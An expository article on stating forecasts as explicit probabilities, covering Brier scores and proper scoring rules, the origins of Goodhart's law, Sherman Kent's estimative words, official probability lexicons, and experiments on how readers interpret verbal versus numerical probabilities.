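# Goodhart's law and the case for stating forecasts as explicit probabilities

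## Probability forecasts, informal judgement and Goodhart's law

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event as a number between 0% and 100%. Weather services publish such forecasts every day, and bookmakers' odds are roughly equivalent. In politics, business and ordinary conversation, most people express uncertainty in words or not at all. Some psychologists, intelligence analysts and online forecasting communities argue that people should use numbers there too, because numerical forecasts can be compared with events and scored. The standard warning about such scores is Goodhart's law, a maxim from monetary economics that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for moving it.

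### One forecast in three forms

Suppose an economist in September expects the Bank of England to cut interest rates. She might keep this hunch to herself, say over lunch that she has a feeling rates are coming down, or write in a newsletter that the Bank will probably cut them. Or she might write that there is a 70% chance that the Bank will announce a rate below the current one by 31 December.

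The hunch is an informal judgement, meaning an opinion about what will happen, with no number attached and no record that anyone could score. She has not said when rates will be cut or by how much, so if they have not moved by the new year, she can still sincerely say that the cut is coming.

"Probably" is a verbal probability, a word or phrase for likelihood. Using it commits her to a direction, since most readers will assume she thinks a cut is more likely than not. They have to guess how much more likely, and their guesses differ enough that Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, campaigned to give such words fixed meanings. If no cut comes, she can correctly point out that she only said "probably".

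"70% by 31 December" is an explicit probability, a number for an event defined clearly enough that anyone can later settle whether it happened. She has committed herself to the view that a cut is a little more than twice as likely as no cut, but she hasn't said that a cut will happen. If she believes the 70%, she expects about three in ten of her forecasts at that level to fail, so one failure is little evidence about her judgement, which can be tested only over a run of forecasts.

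A deadline makes it possible to check a forecast, but advocates of numerical probabilities sometimes credit the percentage for this. If a forecaster says "The Bank will probably cut rates by 31 December", a colleague can count how often her "probably" forecasts come true, even though she gave no number. Nobody could score "There is a 70% chance that rates are coming down", because it has no deadline. Any fair test of what the number adds has to compare a numerical forecast with a verbal forecast about an equally well-defined event.

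The 70% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a particular person, with particular information, believes that something will happen. Someone whose subjective probability of a cut is 70% should value a ticket that pays £1 if the cut comes, and nothing otherwise, at about 70p. A colleague who has just read worse inflation figures may value the same ticket at 40p without either of them having reasoned badly. People can estimate a coin's probability of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but the Bank will make its autumn decisions only once, so nobody will be able to observe afterwards what the "true" probability of a cut was.

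### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

One outcome cannot show whether 70% was a good forecast, so people who assess forecasters look at many forecasts together and measure calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

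A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose three people forecast rain over the same 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. Ada knows only the base rate, which is how often it rains in general, and says 30% every morning. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Ben says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He says 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 6. His calibration is also perfect, and he can tell likely days from unlikely ones. Cora sorts the days exactly as Ben does, but she is overconfident, and says 90% where he says 60% and 0% where he says 10%.

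The usual way to put both qualities into one figure is the Brier score. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which opens with the remark that meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to judge a weather forecast. To compute the score, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and square it. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it does not. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so on yes/no questions it gives figures twice as large.)

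The average score splits exactly into parts. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring by a mathematician who has entered his own department's football forecasting tournaments, sets out the standard version. Group together all the forecasts that share the same stated probability. Then

Brier score = f(1 − f) − discrimination + miscalibration

where f is the share of all the events that happened. The discrimination term is the average squared distance between each group's actual frequency and f. The miscalibration term is the average squared distance between each group's stated probability and its actual frequency. Both averages give each group a weight equal to its share of the forecasts. For the three rain forecasters f(1 − f) is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the rest works out as follows.

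| Forecaster | Forecasts | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Ben | 60% on 40 days, 10% on 60 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Cora | 90% on 40 days, 0% on 60 | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.192 |

Cora still beats Ada, because in this case she gains more from knowing which days are riskier than she loses through overconfidence. Her fault is also easier to correct. Anyone with a record of her forecasts and their outcomes can see that events she gives a 90% chance happen about 60% of the time, and can adjust for it, whereas Ada would have to learn more about the weather to improve.

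The term f(1 − f) depends only on the events. A forecaster who always quotes the base rate scores 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 in one where it rains on one day in ten. A Brier score therefore means little unless the reader knows which questions were forecast, and MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different sets of events.

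### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A score can easily encourage people to misreport their beliefs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide from a large forecasting website, gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, with higher scores better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she says 70%, but 0.7 if she says 100%. Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by always claiming certainty in whichever outcome they think is more likely.

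The Brier score does not have this defect, and the proof takes three lines. Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and q the probability she states. She thinks there is a chance p that the event happens, which would give her a score of (1 − q)², and a chance 1 − p that it does not, which would give her q². So

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

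Her forecast does not affect p(1 − p). The other term is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Since a lower score is better, her best policy is to state what she believes. If she believes 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive or 50% to sound cautious, her expected score is 0.25.

A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. There are infinitely many proper scoring rules. The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then occurs takes an infinite loss.

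The same algebra applies if p is the real chance of the event instead of the forecaster's belief. Then (q − p)² is the penalty for error, which is small when the error is small. A forecaster who is off by ten percentage points on every question loses only 0.01 per question on average. Luck can easily hide a difference of that size, so it takes many questions for scores to separate good forecasters from bad ones. MacKay calculates that if every event really has a 50% chance and one person says 60% each time, then over 100 questions she still has about a 16% chance of outscoring a rival who knows the true probabilities. That chance falls to about 2% over 400 questions.

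The result also rests on the assumption that the forecaster wants only the best expected score. An analyst who fears blame for a missed disaster, or a pundit who is paid to be interesting, has other aims. It also doesn't cover every reward attached to the score. MacKay notes that if an employer pays a weather forecaster a bonus for passing some threshold, honest probabilities may no longer earn the most money, so the bonus has to be proportional to the score.

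### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, tells the story of the law in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997). Around 1970 the Bank asked him to find out how well incomes and interest rates predicted the amount of money that people and firms held. He and his colleagues found a fairly stable relationship for both a narrow measure of money, M1, and a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing bank deposits. The Bank adopted £M3 as its main gauge of monetary conditions. It also used the results as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank credit in 1971.

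Within a couple of years the relationship for £M3 had broken down. The banks, now free to compete, offered such high interest rates on deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. £M3 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, while M1 behaved much as before. Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries in those years, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the relationship for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch.

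In 1975 he presented this observation at a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. His paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in 1984), reviewed Britain's troubles since the change of 1971 and included the law as what he later called a jocular footnote. The usual wording, which he repeats in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". A blunter version in his memoir refers specifically to governments and omits "tend to".

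The hedge is worth keeping because, in the encyclopedia entry, Goodhart describes the law as a throwaway line that rested on "just some limited empirical observation". The events of 1972–74 also had other possible causes, including an oil shock, a property boom and, according to critics at the time, the Bank's lax policy. But he found it hard to explain in those terms why the chosen measures did worst. He gives two general reasons why this might happen. People change their behaviour to suit a new system of control, a point that the economist Robert Lucas developed more rigorously at about the same time. Authorities also want to be seen to hit the targets they set, so they may ignore it when others manipulate the figures.

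The best-known version of the law came more than twenty years after the conference. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the spread of audits and ratings in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more students and employers come to expect it, the less useful it is for identifying good students. She took the link to Goodhart from Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting, who had published a very similar sentence the year before.

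Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, and it makes a larger claim. Goodhart was describing a relationship between the stock of money and the state of the economy, which stopped holding when policymakers relied on it. His account doesn't require anyone to have been trying to raise £M3; the banks were seeking business under new rules. Strathern was describing a single measure and the people it ranks, who know about it and care where they stand. A forecasting score is much closer to her case. Her wording also lacks Goodhart's "tend to", and taken literally it would rule out a target that works, which neither his evidence nor hers could establish.

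### Stating, scoring and rewarding

Arguments about numerical forecasts often conflate stating a number, scoring it and rewarding the score. Scoring means keeping the forecast, waiting for the outcome and calculating how good the forecast was. The reward can be money, promotion, a title or a place on a public ranking.

If an economist writes "70%" in a newsletter and nobody ever checks the forecast against the outcome, there is no measure to corrupt. If she privately calculates her Brier score each year, she has a measure, but nobody else is pressing her to improve it. Goodhart's law applies directly once her employer ties her bonus to the score, because she then has a reason to improve it by means other than better judgement.

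The glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* from FORRT, a project that teaches open research practices, defines the law more broadly, as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. Under that definition, the law would also cover scoring. This view has some merit, because people care about scores even when no money depends on them, and a published league table is a reward to whoever is at the top. Still, the desire for a good score, rather than measurement itself, changes behaviour in such cases.

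A formal model that Goodhart himself helped to write has the same structure. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a statistician who predicts an outcome for each person from characteristics that the person can fake with some difficulty, as a credit applicant might. Everyone wants a favourable prediction. In the simplest case, each person inflates a characteristic by b/c, where b is its weight in the prediction and c measures how hard it is to fake, so nobody fakes a characteristic that has no weight. The model assumes that data from before the prediction mattered are honest, so it cannot prove that unrewarded measures stay honest. It does show that the damage grows with the reward for distortion and shrinks as distortion gets harder.

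The Brier score is less vulnerable to Goodhart's law than most targets because it is a proper scoring rule. Forecasters do best under it by telling the truth, at least while their reward is proportional to the score and they want nothing else. University ratings and measures of the money supply were never designed to give the people affected this incentive to be truthful. Contestants and organisers have still found several ways around the incentive.

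Advocates of numerical forecasts differ in how far they go beyond stating the numbers. Meteorologists have scored their forecasts for generations. One of them, Allan Murphy, whom Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, considered it "an extreme form of inconsistency" to ignore uncertainty when making and communicating a forecast. In world affairs the best-known advocate is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, a leader of the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a forecasting tournament funded by the US government between 2011 and 2015. Tetlock complains that vague forecasts can hardly be wrong, so the people who make them never find out how to do better. His project scored its volunteers and rewarded high scores, if only with status, by naming the top 2% superforecasters each year.

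Metaculus, a forecasting website that opened in 2015, asks its users for precise probabilities on clearly defined questions. It uses them to measure how uncertain each forecaster is, to combine many forecasts into one, and to track who is skilled. The combined forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent predictions, and according to the site it often beats any individual user. Verbal forecasts such as "probably" would have to be converted into numbers before anyone could take their median. The site also awards medals, which makes its scores a target for users.

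Writers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, often attach a percentage to a claim in the middle of an argument, so that readers can see how much weight the writer puts on it and where they disagree. Most of these numbers are never scored. Readers of these forums usually know Goodhart's law in a more abstract form. *Goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, a LessWrong post, defines it as the failure of a proxy once it becomes the target of "optimization pressure". A percentage in a blog post is under very little such pressure, and the usual complaints are that it is pedantic or implies more precision than the writer has.

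## What listeners take probability words to mean

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts concluded in National Intelligence Estimate 29-51 that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds those words stood for. Kent answered that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

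Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the sentence. He reported their answers almost fourteen years later in *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay for fellow intelligence officers. The lowest was about 20%, the highest was 80%, and the rest fell in between. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft and a committee of the intelligence agencies had approved it, yet the board had not agreed even on whether an attack was more likely than not. That shook Kent more than the State Department's misreading. The board had been issuing estimates for months, and he now wondered whether its members had really agreed on any of them.

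A more famous misunderstanding dates from 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. In a memorandum published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, the Chiefs listed shortcomings and asked for an independent evaluation of the invasion force, but still judged that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The landing, at the Bay of Pigs that April, failed within days. In the usual account, the officer who wrote "fair chance" meant about 30%, but the White House understood better odds. The Chiefs' sentence contains no figure, so the 30% comes from what people recalled after the failure, when anyone involved had a reason to remember having doubts.

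The misreading is at least easy to reproduce. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Philip Tetlock co-founded, asked workshop participants what probability "a fair chance" stands for. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a forum post, reports that their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. A reader at the median would have thought the invasion twice as likely to succeed as its reviewer supposedly did. But the participants were interpreting only the phrase, whereas anyone who read the memorandum in 1961 also had the list of shortcomings. The workshop answers don't show whether "30%" would have stopped the invasion.

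People agree on the meaning of some probability phrases much more than others. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article to Kent's essay, Wark gave 41 expressions to intelligence analysts and policy officials and asked them to mark the chances out of 100 that each one conveyed. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people answered within ten points of the most common answer. "Probably" easily met this standard, with 90% of the 240 analysts answering within ten points of the most common answer, 75%. "Serious possibility" did not, because only 49% of analysts came that close to the most common answer, and most replies ranged from 25% to 95%. The test was lenient, since two people who agree by this standard can still be 20 points apart. Wark also found that the 63 policy officials, for whom the analysts were writing, tended to assign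 lower probabilities than the analysts did.

### Ranges, best estimates and membership functions

Wark recorded one number per phrase, so he could not distinguish a reader who takes "probably" to mean almost exactly 75% from one who would accept anything between 55% and 95%. Psychologists therefore often ask for a best estimate and for the lowest and highest probabilities that the word could stand for. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which the typical person's range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

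A membership function gives more detail. It assigns each probability a grade from 0 to 1 for how well the word describes it, where 1 marks a perfect example and 0 marks a probability that the word doesn't cover at all. To obtain the grades, researchers show people wheels of chance with sectors of different sizes, and ask how well a word such as "likely" describes the chance of landing on a given sector. Suppose a reader gives "likely" a grade of 0.2 at 50%, 0.6 at 60%, 1 at 70%, 0.8 at 80% and 0.4 at 90%, and that those are the only probabilities she thinks it fits. The word's peak for her is 70%. Its centre is the average of the five probabilities, weighted by their grades:

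centre = (0.2 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 + 1 × 70 + 0.8 × 80 + 0.4 × 90) / (0.2 + 0.6 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.4) = 216 / 3 = 72%

The grades are not probabilities and do not have to add up to 1. But they predict behavior in other tasks, such as how much people bid for gambles when a forecaster has described the odds in words.

People disagree about the shape of these functions as well as their position. In one experiment 67% of the functions for "unlikely" rose to a peak and then fell, while 25% fell steadily from the lowest probabilities upwards. For someone in the smaller group, a 1% chance is a better example of "unlikely" than a 20% chance. (Some of those functions may have peaked below the lowest probability that the researchers tested.)

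Speakers' choice of words is just as varied. In a 1988 experiment, 20 people looked at wheels showing 11 different probabilities and described them in whatever words they liked. Although they could all see the probabilities, they used 111 different phrases. In about half of the cases, one person's use of a phrase varied more between occasions than the phrase's use varied between people. Listeners also tend to interpret a forecaster's phrase as closer to 50% than the forecaster intended.

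Numbers are also somewhat vague. A colleague who says "70%" probably doesn't mean to rule out 68%. Wallsten and Budescu point to experiments in which people applied a single numerical probability to several wheels with different probabilities, though to a narrower range than they did with a phrase.

### Why "chance" can mean 39% or 18%

Much of the variation comes from what the listener already believes about the event. Wallsten and Budescu conclude that "meanings cannot be legislated", citing an experiment with weather forecasters. The US National Weather Service had allowed its meteorologists to use "chance" in rain forecasts only for probabilities of 30%, 40% or 50%. Despite this training, the forecasters' interpretations varied when they read the word in statements about medicine. On average, they took a "chance" that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained, a very common injury,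 to mean 39%, and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot, which are rare, to mean 18%.

The forecasters let the base rate of each outcome influence how they read the word. This is sensible if the speaker has used the word loosely. But if a doctor has already allowed for a side effect's rarity in choosing the word "chance", her patients will allow for it again. Each patient's interpretation then depends on how common that patient thinks the side effect is, which the doctor doesn't know.

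Other features of the event also affect how people read these words. People gave a higher number to "probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains when the forecast was for December than for October. In a French study, readers gave the same expressions higher values when they described a child's chances of passing a test rather than failing it. The evidence on severity is less clear. One team found that people gave probability words higher values when they described serious illnesses, but serious illnesses are usually rarer, and rarity lowers the values, so the two effects are hard to separate. In another study, cancer patients responded similarly whether the side effect of a blood transfusion was illness or death.

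Context also affects how people interpret numerical forecasts. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate, on scales without numbers, how certain the events seemed. The ratings changed with the context. A 30% risk may therefore feel larger in one setting than in another, but the listener at least knows that the speaker said 30%.

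### Official lexicons

An obvious remedy is an official lexicon that ties probability words to numerical ranges. Kent drew one up with Max Foster, a lawyer on his board. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but abandoned this because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt began with the numbers and had five bands, centred on 93% ("almost certain"), 75% ("probable"), 50% ("chances about even"), 30% ("probably not") and 7% ("almost certainly not"). Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought he was giving language false precision. He dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging people.

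After the intelligence failure that preceded the 2003 war in Iraq, intelligence organisations adopted rules for communicating probability. Dhami and Mandel (2020) report in *Words or numbers?* that nearly all of these organisations chose a list of approved words over numbers, and they think this was the wrong choice. The table shows the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the US analytic standard, beside those of NATO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

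| US intelligence (ICD 203, 2015) | NATO (2016) | IPCC (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | – | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: under 10% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 10–40% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Even chance: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 60–90% | Likely: 66–100% |
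| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: over 90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certainly: 95–99% | – | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

Anyone who reads documents from more than one of these bodies has to remember which scale each one uses. An analyst who believes an event has a 58% chance should call it "likely" in Washington, "an even chance" at NATO and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. An 85% chance is "very likely" on the US scale but only "likely" on the other two. The IPCC's categories also overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". In the review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, Teigen (2022) notes that IPCC authors often use "can" and "could", which are not on their list. He also points out that the scales assume only two possible outcomes. In a large raffle where everyone holds one ticket, all the players have an even chance in the sense of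 an equal one, but that chance is far below 50%.

Some official scales differ greatly from ordinary usage. One health authority proposed that doctors call any medical risk above 1% "high". Students, and even doctors, take "high risk" to mean around 40–50%.

### Do readers follow the lexicon?

*Verbal probabilities*, a 2019 experiment by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, tested whether readers understand the US scale as intended. The researchers showed each of 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the lexicon, a third could see the phrase's numerical range by moving the mouse over it, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Everyone then gave lowest,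 highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the report's writers had in mind.

Wintle and colleagues scored agreement by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the whole span the two ranges cover. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is 10 points out of a span of 19, or 53%. Average agreement was 32% with words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the mouse-over and 66% with brackets. Fewer than half of those with a link clicked on it, and those who did clicked for about two of the eight sentences. Even in this group, agreement was only 44%. Brackets also did better than a separate table in tests of the IPCC scale, including one with samples from 24 countries.

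Nobody in this design saw the range without the word, so the experiment could not show whether the word contributed anything. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) added that condition. Its 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, first saw the NATO scale and then read a scenario in which 1,000 displaced civilians were in danger. A senior analyst judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive or, in other versions, that half would die. Some participants read only the word, some read the word with its range, and some read only the range, such as "a 60%–90% chance".

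Mandel and Irwin measured overlap differently, as the share of the reader's own range that fell inside the official one. Under the earlier measure, someone who took NATO's "even chance" to mean 45–55% would have scored only 50%, because that range is narrower than NATO's. The two experiments' overlap figures are not directly comparable, but in both, scores rose sharply when a number appeared beside the word.

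| What readers saw | US scale: overlap | US scale: best estimate in official range | NATO scale: overlap | NATO scale: best estimate in official range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, no lexicon | 32% | 59% | – | – |
| Word, lexicon on a separate page | 39% | 64% | 40% | 40% |
| Word and range together | 66% | 82% | 72% | 69% |
| Range alone | – | – | 75% | 69% |

The word and range together did no better than the range alone, because the small difference in overlap was well within what chance would produce. An organisation that prints "likely (60–90%)" could therefore drop "likely" without making the probability less clear.

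The experiment's design partly explains the advantage of numbers over words. Readers who were shown the range could copy it when asked what the analyst had in mind. It is more surprising that about three in ten of their best estimates still fell outside it. Participants also judged only one sentence, and it was ambiguous, since "half of these civilians will survive" could mean exactly half or at least half.

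Among people who saw only the word, the median best estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", although everyone had seen the official scale minutes earlier. About 37% of them answered within a point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw the word and the range and 6% of those who saw only the range. Some of the word-only readers also gave almost no range around their 50%, and Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people do not translate probability words into numbers at all. Excluding everyone who answered about 50% narrows the gap between the formats, but readers who saw numbers still agreed better with the scale.

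A lexicon may still help report writers, because they must settle on a range before choosing a word. But it sorts probabilities into a few broad categories, which loses some accuracy, and readers mostly keep using their own meanings. Putting the range in the sentence solves much of the second problem. Between 2004 and 2011, an official in a Canadian intelligence unit went a little further and had analysts write single numbers rather than ranges into their text, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that his staff resisted at first and then got used to it.

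### Combining several forecasts

People tend to combine verbal forecasts differently from numerical ones. Suppose two financial analysts each tell an investor that a share has a 60% chance of rising. Most people average the two figures and conclude that the chance is 60%. If both analysts instead say that a rise is "likely", people tend to conclude that it is "very likely". Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found this difference in eight studies with 7,334 participants. They describe people as "counting" verbal forecasts, treating each one as a further reason to move towards certainty. The effect appeared for real and hypothetical events and for probabilities above and below 50%, and it also affected consumer decisions.

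Counting is sometimes right. Suppose the two analysts start from even odds, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises the probability to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the two pieces are independent, an investor who hears from both should multiply the odds, which gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69%. If both analysts relied on the same company report, the probability stays at 60%. The investor should therefore ask whether the analysts have the same evidence. People draw different conclusions depending on whether the analysts say "60%" or "likely", even though the wording doesn't show whether their evidence is the same.

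Earlier experiments gave a different result. Wallsten and Budescu report that when people judged which probabilities fitted a combination of two phrases, their answers resembled an average of the two meanings, although individuals averaged in different ways. Mislavsky and Gaertig's later studies are better evidence about what people do with advice, because they compared words directly with numbers and also measured the effect on people's decisions. Combining verbal forecasts can also lower listeners' estimates. According to Teigen, when two advisers both say that a rise is "not completely certain", listeners think it less likely than either adviser suggested.

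Words are even harder to use in calculations. Suppose a plan works only if four independent steps all succeed, and an adviser calls each step "likely". If each step has a 70% chance, the plan has a 24% chance of working (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), though the adviser's description may make it sound promising. On the US scale "likely" covers anything from 55% to 80%, so the plan's chance could be as low as 9% or as high as 41%, and even 41% counts as "unlikely" on that scale.

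*Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one with only 26 participants, in which people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Among both intelligence analysts and the public, people who received exact numbers were more accurate and more consistent than those who received words, partly because they more often did the calculation in their heads, while people with words more often guessed. In the last experiment a third format, ranges such as ".70 to .80", gave no advantage over words. A range in brackets after "likely" tells the reader roughly what the analyst means, but someone who has to combine several forecasts is better off with single figures.

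### What words convey besides a probability

A word is a poor substitute for a number if the listener only wants to know the speaker's probability. Many speakers prefer words partly because they can also use them for other purposes. Saying "there's a good chance" shows that the opinion is rough. Vagueness can also be tactful. Teigen cites research in which doctors told patients that a tumour was "possibly" malignant when they thought it probably was. Patients often recognise this kind of understatement, but those who take it literally infer too low a probability.

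Most phrases also have a direction. They draw attention either to the event happening or to it not happening, whatever probability they stand for. Researchers can detect the direction by asking people to complete a sentence. Someone who continues "There is a chance that she will win the match, because..." writes about the player's strengths, and someone who continues "It is uncertain that she will win, because..." writes about her opponent's. The direction a speaker chooses often depends on their earlier estimate. People who have raised their estimate from 30% to 60% tend to call the event "probable", and those who have lowered it from 90% to 60% tend to say it is "not certain". The phrase can therefore give a listener a hint about whether the estimate has risen or fallen, which "60%" wouldn't.

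A phrase's direction influences decisions. In an experiment by Teigen and Wibecke Brun, participants advised a patient on whether to try a controversial new treatment for migraine. Nearly all of them recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain", although people took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%. Among participants who saw a numerical probability instead, 58% recommended the treatment. In an experiment on forecasts, Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, also found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the reverse.

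Kent had noticed the problem in his own lexicon. He warned in a footnote that if an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance of something dangerous, "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than the analyst intends. The Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" supposedly meant about the same probability, but it draws the reader's attention to success. An analyst who has to choose between such phrases cannot easily avoid hinting at what the reader should do, even when recommending policy is not the analyst's job. A doctor has less reason to avoid such hints, since patients usually want her advice, but she can also tell them that the treatment has a 30% chance of working and then say whether she would try it.

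## How much accuracy is lost by rounding numbers into words

When an analyst writes a word instead of a number, even a reader who knows the official definitions loses information. On the US scale, "likely" could mean 57% or 78%. The lost detail matters only if events the analyst would put at 78% happen more often than those she would put at 57%. Some intelligence experts doubt that anyone can draw such fine distinctions in world politics. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

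Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) quote this objection in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and test it with data from the Good Judgment Project. Two of the five authors, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, led the project. The data consist of 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes/no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. Volunteers could enter any whole percentage as the probability. About half of the forecasts were multiples of ten, about a quarter were other multiples of five, and about a quarter were more precise.

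### Scoring the same forecasts twice

Friedman and colleagues first calculated the Brier score of the original forecasts. They then divided the scale from 0% to 100% into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated the score again. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. A forecast exactly on a boundary went up or down at random. The rounding loss is the percentage increase in the Brier score. If a group's score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, its rounding loss was 25%.

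The midpoint represents how a well-informed reader would interpret the word. Someone who knows only that a probability lies between 45% and 55%, and has no reason to favour either end, should treat it as 50%. A reader who knew the forecasters' habits could do better, because forecasters might use the top of one category more than the bottom. Friedman and colleagues therefore tried replacing each forecast with the average forecast in its category, and found that this still lost accuracy.

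They calculated the loss for each question separately, then took the mean and the median over all the questions. This is the cautious choice because all the forecasts on a question share one outcome, so the 888,328 forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

The categories correspond to ways US intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Analysts who write "we assess" or "we judge" convey little more than that they think something is likely to be true, which amounts to a scale with two categories. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence make a scale with three. Strictly, confidence describes how good the analyst's evidence is, but analysts often use it to convey probability. Some reports print a lexicon with seven equally wide categories. The official scale in ICD 203 also has seven, but they are narrow near 0% and 100% and wider elsewhere.

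| Categories | All forecasters: mean loss | All forecasters: median loss | Superforecasters: mean loss | Superforecasters: median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |
| Three | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Seven, equal | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Seven, official US scale | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |

Rounding to the official seven-word scale made the average forecaster only slightly less accurate. It worsened the mean Brier score, which was 0.153 for all forecasters, by 0.7%, or about 0.001. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would lose about as much accuracy by shifting every forecast by three percentage points.

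The loss was small but consistent, and very unlikely to be due to chance. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an early draft that used 288 questions, found that the official scale worsened scores on 72% of them. The published article correctly concludes that such scales "consistently" sacrifice accuracy, but a reader could easily take this to mean that they sacrifice a lot. For seven equal categories, the mean loss of 1.9% was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the median loss was.

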